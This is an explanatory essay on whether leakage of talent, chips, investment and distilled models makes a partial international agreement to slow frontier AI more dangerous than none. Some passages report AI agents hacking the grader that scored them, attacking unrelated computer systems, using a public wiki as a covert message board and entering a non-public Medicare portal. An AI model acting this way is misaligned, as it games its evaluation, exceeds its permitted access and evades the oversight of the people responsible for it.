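# Whether leakage makes a partial agreement on frontier AI worse than none

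## What a partial agreement on frontier AI is and what leakage means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and also the work of building more capable ones. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, do most of that work. Proposals to slow or pause it go back at least to 2023, and some would have governments bind themselves by treaty, as they have with certain weapons and pollutants.

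An agreement to restrain frontier AI is partial if some states that can develop such AI, now or later, have not joined. The states it binds are the coalition, though in some proposals the members are companies. A state outside the coalition is a non-party, or outsider. Restraint can be mild or severe. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities, while a pause stops the growth of frontier capabilities for a time.

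The usual objection to a partial agreement is plausible, but it combines several effects that need to be considered separately. The objection is that outsiders will keep developing frontier AI, perhaps faster than before and perhaps with less care than the states that held back. The coalition would then have given up its position, and the world would be in more danger than if nobody had signed.

The case for restraint starts with three dangers that more capable AI systems might bring. The gravest fear is loss of control, in which a system pursues ends that its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that this could plausibly end in human extinction, and they report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10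 per cent. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a halt. The second danger is misuse, in which somebody uses a correctly working model for cyberattacks or to develop a biological weapon. The third is war, for instance if a new capability undermines deterrence and makes it attractive to strike first.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, gives a recent example of the first danger. A swarm of AI agents from OpenAI attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. It did little damage, but Amodei worried in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over much of the internet.

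### Leakage and catch-up

Suppose state A has a one-year lead over state B, meaning that B would need twelve months to reach A's current capability. A then stops frontier development for six months under an agreement that B has not joined.

B might carry on exactly as it would have without the agreement, in which case A's lead is down to six months when A starts work again. In this case, called catch-up, no engineers, chips or money move from A to B, and B reaches each level of capability on the same day it would have anyway. The agreement shortens A's lead and may change who reaches the next level first.

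Or B might speed up because A has stopped. Engineers from A's idle laboratories take jobs in B, investors follow them, and B's companies buy the chips that A's companies no longer want. In six months B makes progress that would otherwise have taken nine. Those three additional months of progress are leakage, which is the extra frontier development that happens outside the coalition because of its members' restraint. A's lead is now three months, after losing six months to catch-up and three to leakage.

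The word comes from climate policy, where it refers to emissions that rise abroad because one country has cut its own. As in climate policy, the leakage rate is the extra development outside the agreement divided by the reduction inside it. If A's pause removes 100 units of development and B adds 30, the leakage rate is 30 per cent and the world total falls by 70. At 100 per cent, the total does not change. Leakage can also be negative, meaning that A's pause slows development in B as well. Followers often learn from leaders, and one cheap way to do so is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If B relied on distilling A's new models, the pause would slow B by leaving it with less to copy.

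When B merely carries on as before, the leakage rate is zero, however quickly B closes the gap. A coalition can therefore lose its whole lead without any leakage. It can also suffer a good deal of leakage and still finish ahead if it started far enough in front. Evidence that a rival is close behind tells us about catch-up, but does not by itself show that restraint would make the rival go faster.

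### Three possible coalitions

How much can leak, and by what route, depends on who is outside. Three coalitions come up repeatedly in the debate.

The smallest partial agreement would include only American companies. Every foreign developer would be outside it, as would any American company that declined to join, which makes leakage unusually easy. An engineer who wants to keep working at the frontier can change employers without changing cities, and a customer can switch suppliers in an afternoon. Even if the whole United States paused, Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Any leakage to China would shorten that time, and negative leakage would lengthen it.

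A wider coalition would take in the democratic states and leave out China. Amodei's plan of September 2026 passes through this arrangement on its way to a larger one. It has three steps, which in his account need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that somebody other than the company can confirm that it keeps its commitments. Anthropic has committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
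2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance.

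Amodei proposes pacing, in which companies keep training models but take the time to align them (get them to behave as intended) and let outsiders confirm the result. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He also believes that coordinated pacing could provide this time without the United States losing its lead.

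That last belief depends heavily on leakage. Once the democratic states act together, a researcher who moves from one of them to another takes nothing out of the coalition. The leakage that matters is the chips, copied models, people and know-how that reach China, the closest competitor. Amodei's answer for chips is export controls. When he restated the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls would limit both effects, since a rival short of chips finds it harder to speed up or to keep its old pace.

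The third coalition includes only the United States and China, so the closest competitor is a member. Scher and colleagues think that without worldwide enforcement such an agreement would still fail when the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". Catch-up is thus slower than in the other two cases, but leakage could be more drastic. A strict halt in the two countries where most frontier development takes place would leave many engineers and chips idle, and a third state with cheap electricity and no obligations under the agreement might attract both, gaining an industry it did not have before.

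MIRI's proposal, which its Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, begins with these two countries and tries to close that route. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council and would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, potentially for decades. Its main instrument is a ceiling on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into making a model:

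| Size of training run | Rule under the MIRI proposal |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The ceiling is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the proposal would permit. Because better algorithms would let developers do more with the compute they were still allowed, the agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. To let parties verify that others were complying, it would bar anyone from holding more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a high-end AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

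Scher and colleagues see a partial agreement as a step toward a global one, because they think a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly all other states by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that refuse to join. The coalition would control exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and as a last resort it would disrupt dangerous projects outside its borders. The agreement would therefore be partial while other states were being recruited, and would stay partial if the recruiting failed.

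The two plans also rest on opposite judgements about which danger is worse. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead and carry some risk of strengthening authoritarian rule, but they accept both because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

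### What exists in December 2026

Neither plan is in force as an agreement between states. What governments and companies have actually agreed on is much thinner.

The nearest thing to a coalition of American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The name can mislead: President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Under its terms, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

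- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, including whether it breaks into computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

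The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of writing these measures into law later, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. None of its four layers caps the size of a training run or the speed of progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord barely restrains frontier development, so it offers little opportunity to observe leakage.

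During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments announced the agreement, China through Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it remained unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel could help contain an accident, but it doesn't require either country to slow its AI development.

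Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" for AI, without giving details; BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum" guardrails instead. The most specific point came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Because that rule covers only how AI is used, a state could follow it fully while developing more capable systems as fast as it liked. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges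 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

As of December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI development is in force, so nobody can measure the leakage from one. The evidence has to come from models, from what is known about how AI spreads between countries, and from treaties on other subjects.

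### Worse than what?

The claim that leakage makes a partial agreement worse than none is easy to confuse with two weaker claims that are almost certainly true. One is that a partial agreement is likely to do less good than a worldwide one that states kept to. The other is that members of a partial agreement may well lose money and some of their lead. Both can be true whether or not the world would be safer without the agreement.

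The relevant quantity is total risk, the chance of catastrophe from frontier AI built anywhere. It may depend on where AI is developed as well as how much, because the same work may be more dangerous in one place than in another. How much more dangerous is disputed. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposal, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds a superhuman AI by present methods. On that view, it matters little who builds it. Amodei holds that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". If he is right, moving development from a careful company to a careless one adds to the danger even when the total amount of development stays the same. A partial agreement could then leave the world worse off even with a leakage rate below 100 per cent, and the break-even rate would depend on how much the companies differ in care.

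The comparison must also be with what would have happened without the agreement, not with the state of the world on the day of signing. Outsiders would have made some progress anyway, so if Chinese models improve in the year after a Western slowdown, only the part of the improvement that the slowdown caused is leakage. The coalition's own laboratories would also have made progress. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, and a world with no agreement includes any risk that brings.

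The question is therefore whether a given partial agreement, with all the leakage and catch-up that follow from it, would make the total risk from frontier AI higher than if nobody had signed.

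## When leakage makes total risk higher

Whether a partial agreement can raise total risk depends partly on how AI development creates danger. Each new model might add a little danger, or most of the danger might come when somebody first builds a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Leakage can do harm in both cases, but under different conditions. Catch-up alone can do harm in the second case, but it doesn't change total risk in the first.

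### If every unit of development adds risk

Suppose an agreement removes 100 units of frontier development inside the coalition, each carrying one unit of risk. At a leakage rate of L, outsiders add 100 × L units of development. If a unit outside is k times as risky as a unit inside, this extra development carries 100 × k × L units of risk. The agreement has then removed 100 units of risk and added 100kL, so total risk rises when kL is greater than 1, which is the same as

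L > 1/k

If outsiders are as careful as the coalition, k is 1 and leakage has to exceed 100 per cent before the agreement does harm. Restraint would have to cause more development than it prevented, perhaps because a foreign government used the pause to launch a crash programme. If outside development is three times as risky, k is 3 and the agreement does harm once leakage exceeds 33 per cent. Leakage of 30 per cent would leave a small benefit, since the agreement would remove 100 units of risk and add 90. If k were 4, the same leakage would add 120 units, and total risk would rise.

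The formula leaves out development that outsiders would have done anyway, however dangerous, because it is the same with or without the agreement. It also leaves out catch-up. If leakage is negative, the agreement lowers risk both inside and outside, however careless the outsiders are.

This way of counting works well for misuse and smaller accidents, because there are more chances for something to go wrong when more people have more models. It works less well for loss of control, because a single system could be enough to cause it.

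### If the first dangerous system decides the outcome

The numbers in this example are invented. The coalition would reach a dangerous level of capability at month 24 and the outsider at month 32, so the coalition has an eight-month lead. The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the coalition gets there first at month 24, but would be 40 per cent if the outsider got there first on the same date. Each month of delay beyond month 24 lowers the chance by one percentage point, because people have more time to learn how to make such a system safe.

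| Case | Coalition arrives | Outsider arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Month 24 | Month 32 | 20% |
| 6-month slowdown | Month 30 | Month 32 | 14% |
| 12-month slowdown | Month 36 | Month 32 | 32% |
| 12-month slowdown that also delays the outsider by 6 months | Month 36 | Month 38 | 8% |
| 12-month slowdown, outsider no riskier than the coalition | Month 36 | Month 32 | 12% |
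| 6-month slowdown, outsider speeds up by 3 months | Month 30 | Month 29 | 35% |

A 12-month slowdown raises the risk from 20 to 32 per cent even without leakage, because the coalition slows down by more than its lead and the outsider arrives first, at month 32 as originally scheduled. Leakage can cause the same problem with a shorter slowdown. A 6-month slowdown leaves the coalition two months ahead, but if idle engineers and chips speed up the outsider by three months, the outsider arrives first and the risk is 35 per cent. If the outsider instead depends on copying the coalition's models and falls six months behind its original schedule, the coalition stays ahead even with a 12-month slowdown, and the risk is the lowest in the table.

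The coalition can lose the lead without raising the total risk. If the outsider is no riskier than the coalition, the 12-month slowdown still lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12 per cent, because the first dangerous system arrives eight months later than it would have without the agreement. Losing the lead does harm if the outsider's extra risk is larger than the reduction from the delay. The break-even point is an outsider risk of 28 per cent, which the delay lowers by eight points to 20 per cent, the same as with no agreement. Leakage shortens the delay, so three months of it lowers the break-even point to 25 per cent. With more than eight months of leakage, the outsider would build a dangerous system sooner than anyone would have without the agreement, and the total risk would be higher even if the outsider were as careful as the coalition.

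The outcome also depends heavily on how much each month of delay reduces risk. Amodei thinks extra time would have been of little use in 2023, when researchers could learn little about aligning powerful models from the weak ones they had, but is very useful now. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the opposing argument that slowing the frontier may also slow alignment, because alignment researchers need advanced models both to study and to help with the research. If delay did not reduce risk, the 6-month slowdown in the example would gain nothing and the 12-month one would leave the full 40 per cent risk. If each month reduced risk by two and a half percentage points, the 12-month slowdown would break even.

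Nobody can know a lead to the month, either. Suppose the coalition chooses the 6-month slowdown, but the outsider might really be due at month 28. If so, the outsider arrives first and the risk is 36 per cent instead of 14. The slowdown is still worthwhile if the chance of this mistake is below about 27 per cent.

The practical rule is to slow down by less than the lead, leaving a margin for leakage and error. Amodei adopts a version of this rule. As described in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), which criticizes how Amodei writes about China, democracies can slow down only by the lead that American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Amodei on much, and would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard for a deal with China. But if the deal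 failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would also develop AI as slowly as possible without losing to China.

### Insufficient or harmful

In the example, finishing first matters a great deal. That makes sense if the first system either causes the catastrophe or gives its owner a way to prevent later ones. But a safe American system in month 24 might do nothing to stop a dangerous foreign one in month 32. The foreign system would then threaten everybody with or without the agreement, and the coalition would lose no protection by finishing second.

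Probably the most forceful statement of the claim that a partial agreement does harm comes from supporters of a treaty. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, answering objections to its own proposal, writes that one "uncautious non-party AI project" with extinction-level capabilities would be enough to "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar point with the "unilateralist's curse". When several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and they disagree about whether it is safe, the least cautious of them may determine the outcome.

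An outsider may cancel the benefit of the coalition's caution without making total risk higher than it would be with no agreement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outsider has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the coalition has a 10 per cent chance, and the two are independent. With no agreement, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 37 per cent. If the coalition stops completely and the outsider carries on as before, the chance falls by seven percentage points, to 30 per cent. If the outsider were certain to cause a catastrophe, the risk would be the same with or without the agreement.

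The agreement does harm only if the coalition's restraint raises the outsider's risk above 37 per cent, or deprives the world of a coalition system that would have provided protection. MIRI's team makes a claim of this kind, that under partial adoption responsible developers slow down while reckless ones race ahead, which raises the odds of disaster. That is right if the reckless ones speed up because of the agreement, or if they take first place from a much safer developer. It is harder to reconcile with MIRI's view that superintelligence built by present methods would probably be catastrophic whoever built it. With risks of 90 per cent for the coalition and 95 per cent for the outsider in the earlier example, the 12-month slowdown gives a total risk of 87 per cent, which is still lower than the coalition's 90.

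The team's conclusions are about whether partial participation would be enough. It calls a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", and it says that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker" for a coalition with the powers the team proposes.

Others who warn about hold-outs also do not claim that a partial slowdown raises total risk. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Anton Leicht says that if one major developer defects from an industry consensus, "we still face almost as much risk", which implies slightly less risk than with no consensus. Lifland thinks a purely domestic slowdown is unlikely to be enough, because making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He still wants the pause to begin before any deal exists, partly to show China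 that the United States is serious.

An agreement that removes seven points out of 37 may still not be worth making if it costs a great deal, or if governments take it as a reason to stop looking for a better one. Assessing these objections requires evidence about costs and politics rather than about leakage.

### Are outsiders less careful?

In both calculations, it is much easier to argue that a partial agreement does harm if outsiders are riskier than the coalition. Amodei believes this of China, writing in a passage Bauschard quotes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

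The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Grades run from A, worth 4.0, to F.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
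| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (owner) | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

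The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, which supports Amodei's assumption up to a point. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the two national averages, and the institute describes inadequate safety as "a global problem, not a regional one". It therefore matters which outsider receives the leaked development. If the leading American companies formed a coalition without xAI, an engineer who moved to xAI would join a company that scores lower than Z.ai or Alibaba. An agreement between all the democratic states would cover both xAI and Mistral.

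The grades also depend largely on published policy, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would do badly. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, a document describing which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

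According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately. The count also averages 95 models per company, most of which are very unlikely to have been at the frontier, and the article gives no comparable American figure. This is good evidence that outsiders can see very little of Chinese testing, but weaker evidence about how much testing there is.

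The American companies have not been careful about prevention either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. The swarm attack on the AI company Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei was one of several incidents with OpenAI's agents over the summer. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that agents also used a German software wiki as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

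These incidents show that a company with a C for safety can still have serious failures of control, so the coalition's own risk, which the agreement reduces, is not small. They don't show that Chinese companies would have done better, because more capable agents have more opportunities to cause this sort of trouble, and some companies may report it more openly than others.

How careful an outsider is matters most when it is close to a dangerous capability, and by then it could be more or less careful than it is today. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks this position may well change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In December, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety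 as a side issue. Governments' attitudes also matter, and Rendall and colleagues argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, while China does not yet seem bent on racing to build one.

It is reasonable to think that leading Chinese companies are somewhat less careful than the best three American ones. Nobody has estimated k from that difference, and it can't be calculated as a ratio of index scores, because the scores don't measure the chance of a catastrophe. If k were 1.5, the agreement would raise total risk at leakage rates above 67 per cent, and if k were 2, it would do so above 50 per cent.

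### Who would hold power

Many people who worry about leakage to China fear accidents less than they fear that a safe, obedient Chinese system would let the Chinese government dominate other countries. Amodei shares this fear, and gives AI-driven drones as an example of how that might happen.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the argument to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. They illustrate it with a game between two states, in which only the order of the payoffs matters. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. They reject this picture, partly because racing makes catastrophes more likely for the winner too, and partly because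 the first state to build very capable AI might not be able to dominate the rest.

People who worry about who gains power might reject an agreement even if it makes a catastrophe less likely. In the invented example, a 12-month slowdown with an equally careful outsider cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 12 per cent, but in the other 88 per cent of cases the outsider had the first system. Suppose that this always led to domination by the outsider, and that the coalition would have done no comparable harm if it had been first. Anybody who considered such domination more than one-eleventh as bad as a catastrophe would then prefer no agreement. If being first led to domination only half the time, the threshold would be two-elevenths.

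Much therefore depends on how reliably a lead in AI models gives a state power over others. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this link more than he demonstrates it. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained people as well as software, so a country can have the best model without having the best army. Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes it will obey the Chinese state. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run far more copies of its own, both in the economy and in its armed forces.

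People also disagree about whose power to fear. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it.

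If one side's lead looked big enough to let it dominate, the other side would have a reason to act before it was too late. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI projects, if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. In the example, the 20 per cent for the world without an agreement has to include any such risk of war, because in that world the coalition keeps going at full speed.

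## How AI development reaches states outside an agreement

AI development can reach states outside an agreement through chips, researchers, investment, published methods, downloadable models and distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Chinese AI companies already take a good deal from American ones in these ways. They rent American chips abroad, read American papers and distill American models. None of this is leakage, because it happens whether or not anybody slows down. A slowdown might add chips that coalition companies no longer need, and engineers who leave to keep working at the frontier. It would add a lot to some of these flows and nothing to others, and it might reduce part of what reaches outsiders today.

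### Chips

Chips probably matter most, because a state outside the agreement that is short of them can do little with extra engineers or money. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which is consistent with what is known about individual companies. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

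American export controls account for part of the gap. They restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. China makes its own chips, but not enough. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in such figures. The paper also cites executives at leading Chinese companies, who name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint and have less reason to exaggerate.

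The controls have two large gaps, smuggling and rental. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. As of May 2026 the controls did not prohibit this, because they covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to close the rental gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill.

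It is hard to say how much the controls have slowed China down, because nobody knows how close Chinese models would be if their makers could buy chips freely. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in capability has not changed much because the overall gap in computing power has not either. Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese companies to be more efficient. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a very rough guess for o1, the OpenAI model it rivalled, is ten times that. Anthropic counters that companies also need chips to find better algorithms, because they have to run experiments.

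A slowdown would free some of the chips that coalition companies now use for research and training. The surplus might be small under pacing, since the companies would still train models and could use spare chips to serve customers. A long halt could leave many more chips idle. Renting them to foreign customers would be the fastest form of leakage, because no hardware has to cross a border and the customers could start almost at once. Smuggling chips is slower, and building a new chip factory takes years.

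### Researchers and investment

A researcher who changes jobs can take unpublished methods along. This already happens in both directions. For example, people have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. Fewer have reason to go to China. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. But the United States may be becoming less attractive. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an 89 per cent drop in the migration of AI talent to the United States, which was not caused by a slowdown in AI development.

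A halt would give researchers more reason to leave the coalition, because the most interesting jobs in the field would disappear from its territory. Pacing would give them less reason to leave, since companies would still be training models and would need more alignment staff. Researchers who moved to China would also have to share scarce chips with those already there, and experiments account for most of AI companies' spending on computing. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need a new training run to use it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months.

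Investment can move between countries faster than people can. When the Chinese AI company Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it was worth $7 billion. By 17 July it was worth $65 billion, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Private investment in AI is still far smaller in China than in the United States, at $12.4 billion against $285.9 billion, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. If a tenth of the American investment moved to China, the Chinese total would more than triple.

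It is less clear what that money could buy. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI suggests that Chinese companies have more funding than they can spend on computing for research, because the supply of computing is limited. But Anthropic thinks they lack capital as well as computing. If Lambert is right, new investment would mostly bid up the price of the same few chips, and would also make smuggling more profitable. The money would buy more computing in a third state that can legally buy American chips.

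### Published methods and downloadable models

Methods spread quickly even when companies publish little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), several companies followed within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once someone has shown that something can be done, others know where to put their effort. A slowdown would leave fewer of these discoveries to copy.

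Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, which cannot be recalled. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so much of the spread is out of China rather than into it. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Alibaba's Qwen models were used for 1 per cent of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026.

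A third state outside an agreement between the United States and China could start from a model not far behind the frontier. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Those weights are already public, so using them would not count as leakage. The agreement could stop American and Chinese companies from releasing anything stronger. If only the United States slowed down, Chinese companies could keep publishing as before. They might stop anyway, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

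### Distillation

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four ways to distill a stronger model, or use it to train a weaker one. The stronger model can generate practice problems and solutions, output its step-by-step reasoning, clean up training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts. Because American hardware produces the answers, Chinese companies can save their own chips for other work.

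Distillation is common and often legitimate, but American companies forbid competitors to distill their models. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies and attributing 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

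Estimates of how much the Chinese companies gain from distillation vary widely. The highest comes from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, who said in July 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months and could have been a year to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By his estimate, distillation has halved the lead. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from public experiments that distillation lets a company reach similar capability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. That would narrow the gap with the leaders without closing it.

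People who train models tend to think distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, matters less. In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training. But he does not consider this crucial, because the best models now also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace that. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, makes the same point from experience at the developer Zyphra, and adds that Chinese companies could pay experts at home to write the data but distil because it is much cheaper.

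Outsiders cannot directly measure how much distilled data improves a Chinese model. They would have to train the same model twice, with and without that data, and CNAS points out that the ingredients are secret and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Negative leakage

If followers depend on copying the leader, a slowdown should slow them too, but not immediately. Suppose the coalition pauses when the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best American one. Chinese companies could keep learning from the better American models already on sale and improve at close to their old speed. Copying would help less as they approached the level where the Americans had stopped. To go further, they would have to make the advances themselves, with far less computing power.

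Negative leakage is therefore more likely to stop an outsider from overtaking a paused coalition than from catching up with it. An outsider could still overtake, because a model can surpass the one it was distilled from. Lambert notes that Anthropic's Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. Under pacing, negative leakage would be weaker because better American models would keep appearing.

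Decent evidence suggests that the followers depend on the leader. Every model at the overall frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the scaling laws that guide their training, and reasoning models. Chinese companies also watch American releases closely. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

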